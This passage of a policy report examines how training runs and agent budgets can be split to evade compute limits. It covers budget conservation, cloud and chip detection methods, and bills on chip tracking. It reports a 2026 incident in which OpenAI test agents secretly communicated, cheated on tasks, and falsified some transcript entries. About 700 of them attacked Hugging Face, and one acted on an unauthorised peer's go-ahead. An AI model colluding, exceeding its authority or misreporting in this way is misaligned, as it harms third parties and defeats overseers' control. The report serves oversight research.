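They couldn't find a goal that reliably produces this behaviour. One candidate, utility indifference, compensates the agent for being shut down, so it expects the same value whether or not somebody presses its stop button. This is meant to remove any reason to interfere with the button, but it also removes any reason to build machinery that obeys it.

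Suppose an agent is writing control software for heavy machinery and can make the machinery either stoppable on command or unstoppable. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets 100 units of value with stoppable machinery and 101 with unstoppable machinery, which is slightly easier to build. If somebody presses it, the values before compensation are 0 and −1,000 respectively. The compensation raises them to 100 and 101, so the agent builds the unstoppable machinery. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the advantage of building unstoppable machinery and however great the harm.

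They also reject simply penalizing the creation of agents without stop buttons, because the penalty gives the agent a reason to look for creations that fall outside the definition. And an agent that had to preserve its stop button no matter what might use enormous resources checking it repeatedly.

Later papers have made progress in simplified settings. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that can build either a stoppable or an unstoppable car assembly line. An agent that took account of what would happen after a shutdown avoided the unstoppable line, but it gained a weak incentive to lobby. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify an agent's goal so that the agent creates only correctable agents. It proves that the method works in a model where the actions that create uncorrectable agents are known in advance, which they would not be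 in the real world.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) claims a guarantee that covers agents that create other agents and bounds the probability of a violation even when an agent has learned its values imperfectly. If an adversary can modify the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the agent will ever break the rules, but Nayebi shows that a check is possible over a limited period.

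The problem can also arise inside a single agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that an agent whose reasoning creates intelligent subsystems must keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with its goals.

### Budgets and permissions that pass from parent to child

Businesses already have a simpler version of this problem, because agents that start or call on other agents can run up large bills. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a team's research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. Ye and Tan also examined eight common software frameworks for building agents. All could limit the number of steps and the running time, but none had a formal rule to hold agents to a common budget when they delegate work.

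Their remedy is to take every child's budget out of its parent's:

parent's own spending + budgets of all its children ≤ parent's budget

The children must follow the same rule when they create agents of their own, so the rule limits every generation. An agent with $50 can start one child or a thousand, and the whole family can still spend only $50. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this for any tree of agents, however often they retry a failed step. The proof assumes that the software holds every agent to its own limit.

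That assumption is hard to meet. The software often learns what a model call cost only after it ends, so one expensive call can exceed the budget. Telling the agent its limit isn't enough either, since Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded tight budgets stated in their instructions. The software can reserve the highest possible cost before each call, but this ties up money that the agent may not need.

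A child should also get no permissions that its parent lacks. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes schemes in which an agent passes on a signed permission that the recipient can narrow but not widen. This works for access to tools and files, which many agents can share, but not for money, because two agents can't spend the same dollar. In one such scheme, AIP, each permission carries its own spending ceiling, so two children with ceilings of $500 each could together spend $1,000 unless some other program keeps a running total.

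### One total for each person or company

A budget that passes from parent to child doesn't restrain a user who starts many parents. If a provider limits each agent to $50, a user who starts 100 agents can spend $5,000. If the provider instead sets one limit of $500 for the user, all of the user's agents share that $500, however many there are.

The table shows the most that 100 agents could spend, depending on who starts them.

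| Limit | One agent starts the other 99 | One user starts all 100 | Ten users start ten each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 for each agent | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $50 for each agent a user starts, shared with its descendants | $50 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $500 for each user | $500 | $500 | $5,000 |

A shared limit requires an up-to-date record of what all the agents have used. Zhu and Wang show how easily that record goes wrong. Suppose a user allows two paid actions, and a controlling program allots one each to agents A and B. B uses its action. A sends a payment, but the reply gets lost, so the program marks A as failed and returns its allowance to the pool. B uses that allowance too, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents have carried out three paid actions under a limit of two, although each of the program's steps looked correct at the time.

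To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep money reserved until the system has proof of what happened to a payment. At every moment,

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = amount issued

If the proof never arrives, the user permanently loses that part of the budget.

If two groups of agents lose contact when both can see the last $20 of a budget, both may spend it. The user can divide the money beforehand, so that each group can carry on alone, but then neither can use what the other has left over. Or the groups can share one pool and stop spending whenever they lose contact. Zhu and Wang prove that no system can let every cut-off group spend the same unallocated money without risking an overspend.

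Their method also requires every payment to pass through a gateway that the agents cannot bypass or alter. They tested it with formal models and with simulated crashes on a small database, but not in a working business. Even a perfect gateway covers only what passes through it, which excludes an open model that the user runs on private hardware. Because the price of a given result keeps falling, $500 also buys more work every year.

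### Identifying the person responsible and recording messages

To apply one limit to the combined use of all of a user's agents, a provider has to know whose agents they are. Each agent could carry an identifier that names the person or company it works for and lists the agents that passed the work down to it. The identifier has to lead to a person because most agents, as Ye and Tan observe, exist for one task and then disappear, which usually makes punishing them pointless.

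Group limits are harder to apply when groups share an agent. If two companies' agents ask the same specialist agent for help, the provider should count each request against the budget of the company that made it, and the specialist must not combine the two budgets. Zhu and Wang warn that if two budgets passed down to an agent come from the same original budget, adding them together gives the agent more than anyone authorised.

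Identifiers are also unreliable unless a trusted authority verifies who holds them, since one person can otherwise pose as many. Ansari notes that identity checks for training usually concern large customers with long jobs, whereas checks on the use of models would have to handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them from programs. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on privacy. Ansari assessed twenty ways of governing the use of models and found that fifteen build on technology already in commercial use, but rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

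None of these measures limits agents that cooperate but have different owners. In the last column of the table, ten users together spend $5,000 while each stays within their own limits, and correct identifiers would show ten different people. If one user's agent pays another's, the payment at least counts against the payer's budget, but there is no payment to record when agents help each other for free.

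Records of messages between agents could reveal such cooperation, but a regulator would have to decide which contacts matter. An agent that books trips may deal with the agents of thousands of hotels, and it would make little sense to treat all their owners as one customer. A sensible rule would apply to agents working on a common project, much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to people acting in concert. Enforcing it would require records from every provider involved, and would miss messages the agents sent outside the monitored channels.

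### The Hugging Face incident

Agents belonging to a single company, OpenAI, made such unmonitored contact in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, investigated together with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

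No person had told the agents to cooperate or to attack anyone. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, and they looked for ways to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

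Together, the agents reached results that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent sent an estimated 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this agent. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that this agent had taken over research from another agent with the same task but a smaller budget. The smaller budget therefore didn't limit how much work went into the task.

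OpenAI concludes that communication let the agents pool work and computing power across separate tests. A shared budget limits a group's total use, but it would not by itself have stopped the agents from combining allowances that OpenAI had already given them. Keeping agents apart requires separate controls.

The incident also exposed a weakness in how agents pass on permissions. One agent paused after recognising in its written reasoning that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems was wrong. It continued after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but the incident suggests that software outside the agent should check permissions too. Some agents refused to join the attack even though there was no such check.

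Investigators had far more complete records than a regulator could normally expect, and still struggled to use them. METR worked with the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. A small part of the relevant activity was missing, and there was so much material that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says were often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had produced, though only in small tests. OpenAI says in its technical report that no attempt to falsify records that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means different logs.

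People at OpenAI had also seen warning signs. In late May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages. Another alert followed on 27 June, when on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't realise how significant the communication was. OpenAI discovered the full extent of the activity only after another alert on 19 July.

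OpenAI says that communication between agents can create risk, though it is not harmful in itself. It believes that training its models to cooperate through an approved tool also led them to cooperate in settings where this was forbidden. It now isolates tests more strictly, uses several independent controls, and monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

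OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made this estimate after using lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations of misbehaving agents to establish whether different copies of a model colluded. In OpenAI's case, a single company could provide the messages and transcripts needed to answer that question.

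## Detecting divided training

OpenAI could reconstruct what its agents had done because the agents ran on its own systems and left records there. A regulator looking for a secretly divided training run has no such records of its own, but it can get information from the cloud companies that rent out chips, from the chips themselves, or from people who know about the run. Researchers have proposed methods for using each source, but most depend on records or hardware that don't yet exist.

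### Adding up jobs from cloud records

The most detailed method for rented chips comes from Seferis and Fist, who argue that cloud providers already collect most of the necessary information. They make five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
2. Providers can record how much hardware each job uses, for how long, and how much data it exchanges, without reading the customer's code or data.
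3. Providers verify who their customers are.
4. Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using code numbers in place of customers' names if they wish.
5. Developers want to finish training a frontier model within about 18 months. A typical run takes about 100 days.

Seferis and Fist don't expect to make secret training impossible. They would consider the method a success if it forced a hidden run to take three years or more, because more advanced models would exist by then. This aim is reasonable if the danger comes from having the newest model, but it is less reassuring under a fixed cap, since a model too dangerous to train today may still be dangerous in three years.

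The provider first sorts jobs, classifying as training any job the customer declares to be training. For every other job, it checks three figures against set limits: the total number of operations, the number of operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and a job that reaches only one or two counts as potential training. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because small jobs can add up to a large one. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

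The provider then examines each customer's training and potential training jobs together. It adds up the compute used by jobs that ran one after another, and by jobs that ran at the same time, but only if the simultaneous jobs exchanged more than a set amount of data. Finally, it combines the two kinds. If any total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined jobs ran faster than a set speed, the provider flags the customer for inspection.

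Suppose a provider flags any customer whose training jobs total at least 10^26 operations. If one customer runs three successive jobs of 4 × 10^25 operations each, the provider flags that customer because the total is 1.2 × 10^26, even though no single job reaches the threshold. If three customers with no known connection run one such job each, the provider flags none of them, because each customer's total is only 4 × 10^25.

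The speed test might still catch them. Seferis and Fist want to set the speed threshold so low that a frontier model would take at least three to four years to train without exceeding it. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years gives about 10^18 operations per second, roughly the full nominal speed of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A job of 4 × 10^25 operations that lasts 60 days runs about seven times as fast, so the provider would flag all three customers separately. An inspector would find three jobs, each well below the legal threshold, and would still have to discover that the second and third each started from the previous job's model.

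Such a strict speed limit makes renting under several names much less useful. But it also flags everyone who rents more than about a thousand H100s, even for a day.

### False alarms among honest customers

The method can also flag a customer for running unrelated jobs. The provider adds up simultaneous jobs only if they exchange data, but it adds up successive jobs whenever they belong to the same customer. A company that trains twelve unrelated models one after another, using 10^25 operations for each, reaches a total of 1.2 × 10^26. It looks the same to the provider as a company that trains one model in twelve stages.

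Whether a customer reaches the threshold depends heavily on how far back the provider looks. A customer that keeps about 2,100 H100s busy at full speed for 18 months performs 10^26 operations. That would reach the threshold even if the work were weather forecasting, because one high figure is enough for a job to count as potential training.

The provider may also overestimate how much work a customer has done. The sorting step uses a job's "theoretical" operations, presumably the number the chips could perform at full speed. Epoch AI assumes that developers achieve 15 to 35 per cent of that speed in pre-training, so a job that the provider records as 10^26 operations may have performed 3.5 × 10^25 or fewer. Some providers collect data on how busy the chips are, which would let them correct the figure.

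Seferis and Fist accept these errors because they would rather carry out some unnecessary inspections than miss a dangerous run. They think the burden is small because so few companies can afford frontier training. This is plausible for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but under the 10^24 FLOP cap in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the same rules would flag far more customers. Nobody knows how many, because Seferis and Fist did not test their method on real cloud records. They note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't resemble frontier training.

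A classifier, a program that learns to recognise training from patterns in power use and network traffic, could reduce the number of inspections. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, a classifier produces many false alarms when training is rare. If 100 out of 10,000 jobs are training and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of both training and other jobs, it correctly flags 95 jobs and wrongly flags 495. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against customers trying to deceive them, and that accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers.

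An inspector could clear an honest customer by establishing what each job started from. Cloud providers don't collect this information because doing so would violate customers' privacy. Chips could in principle certify it without revealing the model, but Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building this into hardware would take two to four years.

### Training runs that exchange very little data

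Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails when the parts of a run can train almost independently, because the provider sees several separate jobs and has no reason to add them together. For example, a developer might train specialised parts of a model separately and join them at the end. Researchers have reported some success with this on a small scale, but Seferis and Fist doubt that it would work at the frontier. Detection would be harder still if each part could also be small.

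They expect ordinary distributed training to remain detectable. They would set the limit on data exchange by multiplying the size of a frontier model by its expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If its copies exchanged that much in each of 100,000 updates, the total would be 20 million gigabytes, and a limit three orders of magnitude lower would be 20,000 gigabytes. A run that communicated 500 times less would still exchange 40,000 gigabytes, twice the limit. The exchanges would also come at regular intervals, whereas a normal training job sends almost nothing to the outside world.

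The 500-fold reduction comes from experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters. A much larger model, Covenant-72B, has since been trained with infrequent, heavily compressed exchanges. A provider would now need a lower limit than Seferis and Fist had in mind, and that would link more jobs that merely share some data for ordinary reasons. Seferis and Fist think that if the necessary exchange ever falls close to zero, regulators may need chips that can certify their own computations.

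The method also isn't designed to detect small jobs that do a lot of harm. Seferis and Fist mention that people can remove the safety training from an open model, which takes far too little compute to set off any of these tests.

### What customer checks and shared records would add

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require providers to verify who is renting their chips. According to Ansari, proposed rules cover a customer's name, owners, key staff and stated purpose. A 2023 proposal by Egan and Heim, which Ansari summarises, would have providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, an H100 running at full nominal speed would take about 28 million hours to reach it. A warning at a quarter of the threshold would come after 7 million chip-hours,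 in time to flag a customer whose job will reach 4 × 10^25 operations.

A cloud provider can't see what a customer rents from other providers. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues on which Seferis and Fist base their method, proposes that providers keep records for regulators and in some cases enforce the rules. The table shows what sharing these records would add for the three jobs of 4 × 10^25 operations, using only the test of total compute.

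| Who runs the three jobs | Each provider uses its own records | Providers share records by customer | Providers also identify the owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One customer at one provider | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| One customer at three providers | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| Three companies with one hidden owner, at three providers | Missed | Missed | Flagged if the check finds the owner |
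| Three independent firms | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Seferis and Fist think sharing records is technically easy but politically difficult, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common system. They suggest that providers might start sharing voluntarily. Their assumption about customers' identities is also demanding, because the names, addresses and payment details that providers already collect may lead only to a front company.

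No general duty to pool such records appears to be in force. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, included identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers. The closest current rule is BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026. According to National Law Review, chip suppliers are expected under this rule to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres run on their customers.

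That rule applies only to customers tied to China and other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at about 750 H100s. Since the rule measures capacity rather than total operations, a customer can't stay below the limit by dividing a run into successive stages. At full speed, 750 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in a year.

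But a supplier's records of customer checks don't show how much compute went into a model. The rule doesn't make rival cloud companies combine their records, and it doesn't help find an American or European developer that divides its own training. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia is also planning disclosure rules, and that its trade minister said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use.

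### Random checks of the chips

Regulators could also look for evidence on the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupt the chip at random moments and record a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The owner would have to keep a detailed account of every training run and show which run produced each fingerprint. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and check for tampering. A single fingerprint from a forbidden run would be enough to expose it.

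One might expect a developer to escape by spreading the run over so many chips that most of them never record a fingerprint. Shavit proves that this doesn't work. Suppose the owner has N chips and the run needs W chip-days of work. If each chip works on it for t days, the run uses W ÷ t chips. If a chip records f fingerprints a day on average, the chance that it records at least one during the run is 1 − e^(−f × t). When inspectors check s chips after the run,

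chance of detection = 1 − [1 − (W ÷ (N × t)) × (1 − e^(−f × t))]^s

The theorem states that this chance never falls when the owner uses more chips for less time each. The total work stays the same, so the expected number of fingerprints does too. With more chips, fewer fingerprints land on a chip that already has one, so more chips carry evidence. One line of the published proof omits a logarithm, but the result holds after the correction.

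In the following example, the owner has 1,000 chips, the run needs 3,000 chip-days, each chip records one fingerprint every ten days on average, and inspectors check 20 chips.

| Chips used | Days per chip | Expected fingerprints | Chips expected to carry one | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 30 | 300 | 95 | 86% |
| 300 | 10 | 300 | 190 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 300 | 259 | 99.8% |

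The proof also covers chips that work one after another, so handing the run to a new group of chips halfway through doesn't help either.

Using fewer chips for longer lowers the risk of detection only slightly, because inspectors have more chances to find the run before it ends. Suppose they check 20 chips every 30 days, and fingerprints are frequent enough that every chip in the run carries one. A run on 100 chips for 30 days has an 88 per cent chance of being detected. A run on 10 chips takes 300 days and has an 87 per cent chance of being detected over ten rounds of checks, so the developer spends nine more months training to reduce the risk by about one percentage point.

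These results depend on inspectors having a complete list of the owner's chips and choosing from it at random. Every chip must also record fingerprints at times the owner can't predict, and inspectors must be able to recognise a tampered chip. The theorem assumes that dividing the run doesn't change the number of operations. In practice, distributed training usually takes more, which would leave more fingerprints and make detection more likely.

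A fingerprint proves a violation only if the chip recorded it after the run had passed the legal limit. Shavit therefore guarantees the stated chance of detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. A regulator that wants to catch smaller violations can base its inspections on half the limit, but it must then check more chips.

Dividing a run among owners is a more serious problem than dividing it among chips. Suppose ten companies own 1,000 chips each and contribute ten chips apiece to the 30-day run. If inspectors check 20 chips at only one company, their chance of finding the run falls to 17 per cent. Checking 20 chips at each company brings it back to 85 per cent but takes ten times as many checks. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as a single pool, so that it doesn't matter who owns them.

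Shavit estimates that if there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a training run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Lower limits require more checks, so a cap of 10^24 operations would need roughly ten times as many.

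Important parts of Shavit's design are still missing. Many older chips lack the security features it needs. Chips also cannot reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Ansari finds that counting operations on the chip and proving how a model was trained are among the least mature mechanisms in AI governance. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counting would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more years to reach enough chips.

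### Finding hardware that nobody has declared

A random check can't find a chip that is missing from the list. Rahman considers this harder case, in which a developer keeps its own hardware at small, undeclared sites, and rates several countermeasures by how well they would work if governments adopted them.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
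| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limit on memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

The ratings are Rahman's judgements, not simulator results. Rahman recommends the first four measures and rejects the last two. Rahman doesn't rank financial investigation but calls it very well suited to this problem, because investigators already look for people who split payments to stay below reporting limits.

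A registry would record who owns each chip and require owners to report sales and disposals. A location check would then test whether the chip is where its owner claims. In the version Rahman describes, trusted servers send the chip a coded challenge and measure how long the answer takes. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. If many chips stopped answering at once, the authorities would have reason to investigate. Many chips already in use lack the firmware needed for the check, so it won't cover them before they wear out or become obsolete.

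Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. They work better against large operations, because every site needs people to set it up and maintain it. If each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the operation, the chance of at least one report would be about 10 per cent with 10 people and about 63 per cent with 100. People working on a secret government programme would probably be much less willing to come forward, and a foreign reward scheme would have trouble reaching them.

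The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, is more confident. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. Rahman's own figures don't support this for smaller runs. In the simulator, a run of 10^26 operations needs 4,706 sites, but a run of 10^25 needs only 34, and a run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 needs 2, which a handful of trusted people could operate.

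Financial investigation is also less likely to catch smaller training runs. Rahman expects authorities to notice a private company in a market economy that spends the $441 million needed to match Llama 3.1-405B, but the $1.6 million needed to reach 10^24 FLOP would be much easier to overlook.

Inspections have a useful precedent in the United States and Russia, which, according to Rahman, inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Finding one site could expose the whole network, but some training methods allow training to continue after a site is lost, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time. MIRI's plan would also have governments locate most existing AI chips when the treaty takes effect. This would leave an evader fewer chips to hide and help against small operations as well as large ones.

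### Why the two papers disagree about traffic

Seferis and Fist treat data exchange as a good sign of divided training, while Rahman considers traffic monitoring almost useless. Both views can be right, because Seferis and Fist have cloud providers in mind and Rahman has internet providers in mind. A cloud provider knows which customer is renting which chips, how fast those chips are working and how much data leaves each job, and it only has to compare the large jobs. An internet provider carries traffic for many homes and businesses, most of it encrypted, and doesn't know which buildings contain AI chips. An amount of data that looks suspicious between two rented clusters may not stand out on the public internet.

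Rahman's pessimism is therefore no reason to abandon cloud records, though Seferis and Fist's optimism doesn't extend to a developer that owns its chips. Monitoring the large clouds could still make evasion more expensive by pushing developers towards many small private sites. Whether regulators had a chip registry would then matter much more.

Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, don't fit neatly into either setting. They keep customer records like other clouds, but the more neoclouds there are, the less realistic it is to assume that fewer than ten providers need to cooperate.

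### Bills on chip location and whistleblowers

The United States is close to requiring some form of location check. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes a bill that would have the Commerce Department require these checks on advanced AI chips and make chip companies report evidence of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on the final version of this one.

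The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to questions about his account. Nvidia has since announced that neocloud customers outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

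The committee's version of the bill doesn't require electronic tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its list of acceptable mechanisms, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and a deadline that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for audits they expect. The objection is sound, and Shavit's theorem, which relies on random selection, would not apply to such audits.

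Even a strict version of the bill would provide only part of the registry Rahman wants. The bill covers only chips sent abroad and aims to reveal whether they have reached countries such as China. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal what it is computing.

A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report illegal chip exports. The Senate passed it in 2026 and sent it to the House. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that whistleblowers would receive 10 to 30 per cent of any fines resulting from their information. Employers could not retaliate against them, and credible reports would have to lead to an investigation within 60 days.

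The bill wouldn't reward an employee who reported a secret training run on lawfully purchased chips. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training, but its rewards would depend on the fines. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, from which the same percentages would give a whistleblower $100,000 to $300,000. That may not be enough to persuade a well-paid engineer to risk their career, even with legal protection.

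## When splitting pays, and how a limit's design changes that

Weak fines give whistleblowers little reason to come forward, and they also give developers little reason to obey. A developer deciding whether to split its work can compare the cost of doing so with the cost of following the rule. Splitting pays when

extra cost of splitting + chance of detection × penalty < cost of complying

If the law doesn't add the parts together, splitting breaks no rule and carries no penalty. The penalty matters when the law does add them and the developer hides that they are connected. Complying with a reporting duty costs the developer what it spends on paperwork, tests and audits, while complying with a ban costs it the value of the model it has to give up.

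### Splitting to avoid a reporting duty

Published estimates of compliance costs are a weak basis for this calculation. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls them "notoriously unreliable" and compares some official figures with estimates from chatbots acting as compliance officers. For first-year risk assessments under California's privacy law, the official estimate was 120 hours, while Claude and Grok projected 400 to 580. SB 53 imposes different duties, so these hours are only a stand-in. At a guessed rate of $200 an hour, 580 hours would cost $116,000.

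The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million. IAPP's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* notes that the attorney general can seek it only from large frontier developers, and that the law doesn't specify any enforcement against smaller ones. A smaller developer therefore has little financial reason to split its work, because the law sets no fine for ignoring the duty.

Suppose a large developer plans a training run just above 10^26 operations at a cost of $100 million. Spreading the run over distant sites would waste at least 2 per cent of the compute by Rahman's estimate. That is at least $2 million, far more than the paperwork costs. Dividing the run among sister companies might cost only $50,000 in legal fees, though that figure is also a guess. The developer would save $66,000 this way if a court held that the law doesn't add the companies' compute together. If the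 law does add it, and the developer has a 20 per cent chance of paying the maximum fine, the expected cost of splitting rises to $250,000, which is more than the paperwork costs. With these inputs, any chance of detection above about 7 per cent is enough to deter splitting.

The answer changes if compliance costs much more. A developer that would have to spend $2 million on audits and staff would save money by not complying, even if it were certain to be fined $1 million. European fines are a stronger deterrent. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of €300 million, so even a 1 per cent chance of being fined has an expected cost of €3 million.

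A company spending $100 million on a model probably wouldn't take a legal risk to save $66,000. A developer that splits a run to avoid a reporting duty more likely wants secrecy, or fears delay or the results of an audit. Secrecy or avoiding those problems could be worth far more to it than the savings on paperwork, but any figure would also be a guess.

### Splitting to evade a ban

A developer that obeys a ban goes without the model, so the cost of splitting is the whole cost of the secret run. Rahman estimates that the hardware for breaking the proposed treaty's 10^24 FLOP cap costs $1.6 million. If the model is worth $100 million more to the developer than the best lawful one, only a very large penalty will deter it. The table shows the smallest sufficient penalty, with and without confiscation of the model.

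| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the developer keeps the model | Penalty needed if the authorities confiscate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $984 million | $884 million |
| 20% | $492 million | $392 million |
| 50% | $197 million | $97 million |
| 90% | $109 million | $9 million |

Both the value of the model and the chances of detection are guesses, and a model worth ten times as much would need penalties at least ten times as large. But the table shows why fines like New York's, whose maximum starts at $1 million, could not enforce a ban. Prison sentences for executives might deter a company where no realistic fine would, but neither is likely to deter a government that trains the model itself.

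The cost of splitting is a stronger deterrent at higher compute levels. Rahman estimates that a run the size of Llama 3.1-405B's would cost $441 million across small sites, so splitting it would pay only if the resulting model were worth more than that.

### Whether developers have done this

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that companies may have an incentive to keep their models just below a compute threshold. It names no developer that has split a training run to stay below one. Cursor seems to have trained Composer 2.5 in stages for ordinary commercial reasons.

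The lack of a named case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. California's law has applied only since January 2026. A developer that lawfully used a gap in the counting rules would have had no duty to disclose it, and one that successfully hid a split wouldn't have disclosed it either.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) calls secret training of a frontier model "vanishingly unlikely" because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and lie to the government, with a good chance of getting caught. That is a fair point about large hidden runs by established companies, but it doesn't apply to lawful splitting, which requires no lie, or to the much cheaper runs that would break a low cap.

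### Two rules against splitting cash deposits

The term "compute structuring" comes from American banking law, which has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Banks must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, and the law deals in two ways with customers who split their deposits.

One is a mechanical rule that applies regardless of the customer's reasons. The federal regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all the bank's domestic branches count together, and a weekend deposit counts towards the next business day.

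The other is an anti-avoidance rule, which makes it a crime to structure transactions to evade a report. Congress created the offence in 1986 because drug traffickers were laundering money this way and several appeal courts had held that it wasn't a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. The U.S. Code sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

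| Conduct | Mechanical rule | Offence, as the law now stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two deposits of $6,000 at two branches on one day, for convenience | The bank reports them if it knows they belong together | No offence |
| $9,500 twice a week, because that is what a shop takes in | No report | No offence |
| $9,500 twice a week, to avoid a report | No report | Offence |
| Ten payments of under $10,000 at ten banks on one day, to avoid a report | No report, because each bank sees only its own | Offence |

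The mechanical rule applies even to people with innocent motives, but it misses anyone who waits a day or goes to another bank. The offence covers those people, but a prosecutor has to prove their purpose.

### *Ratzlaf v. United States*

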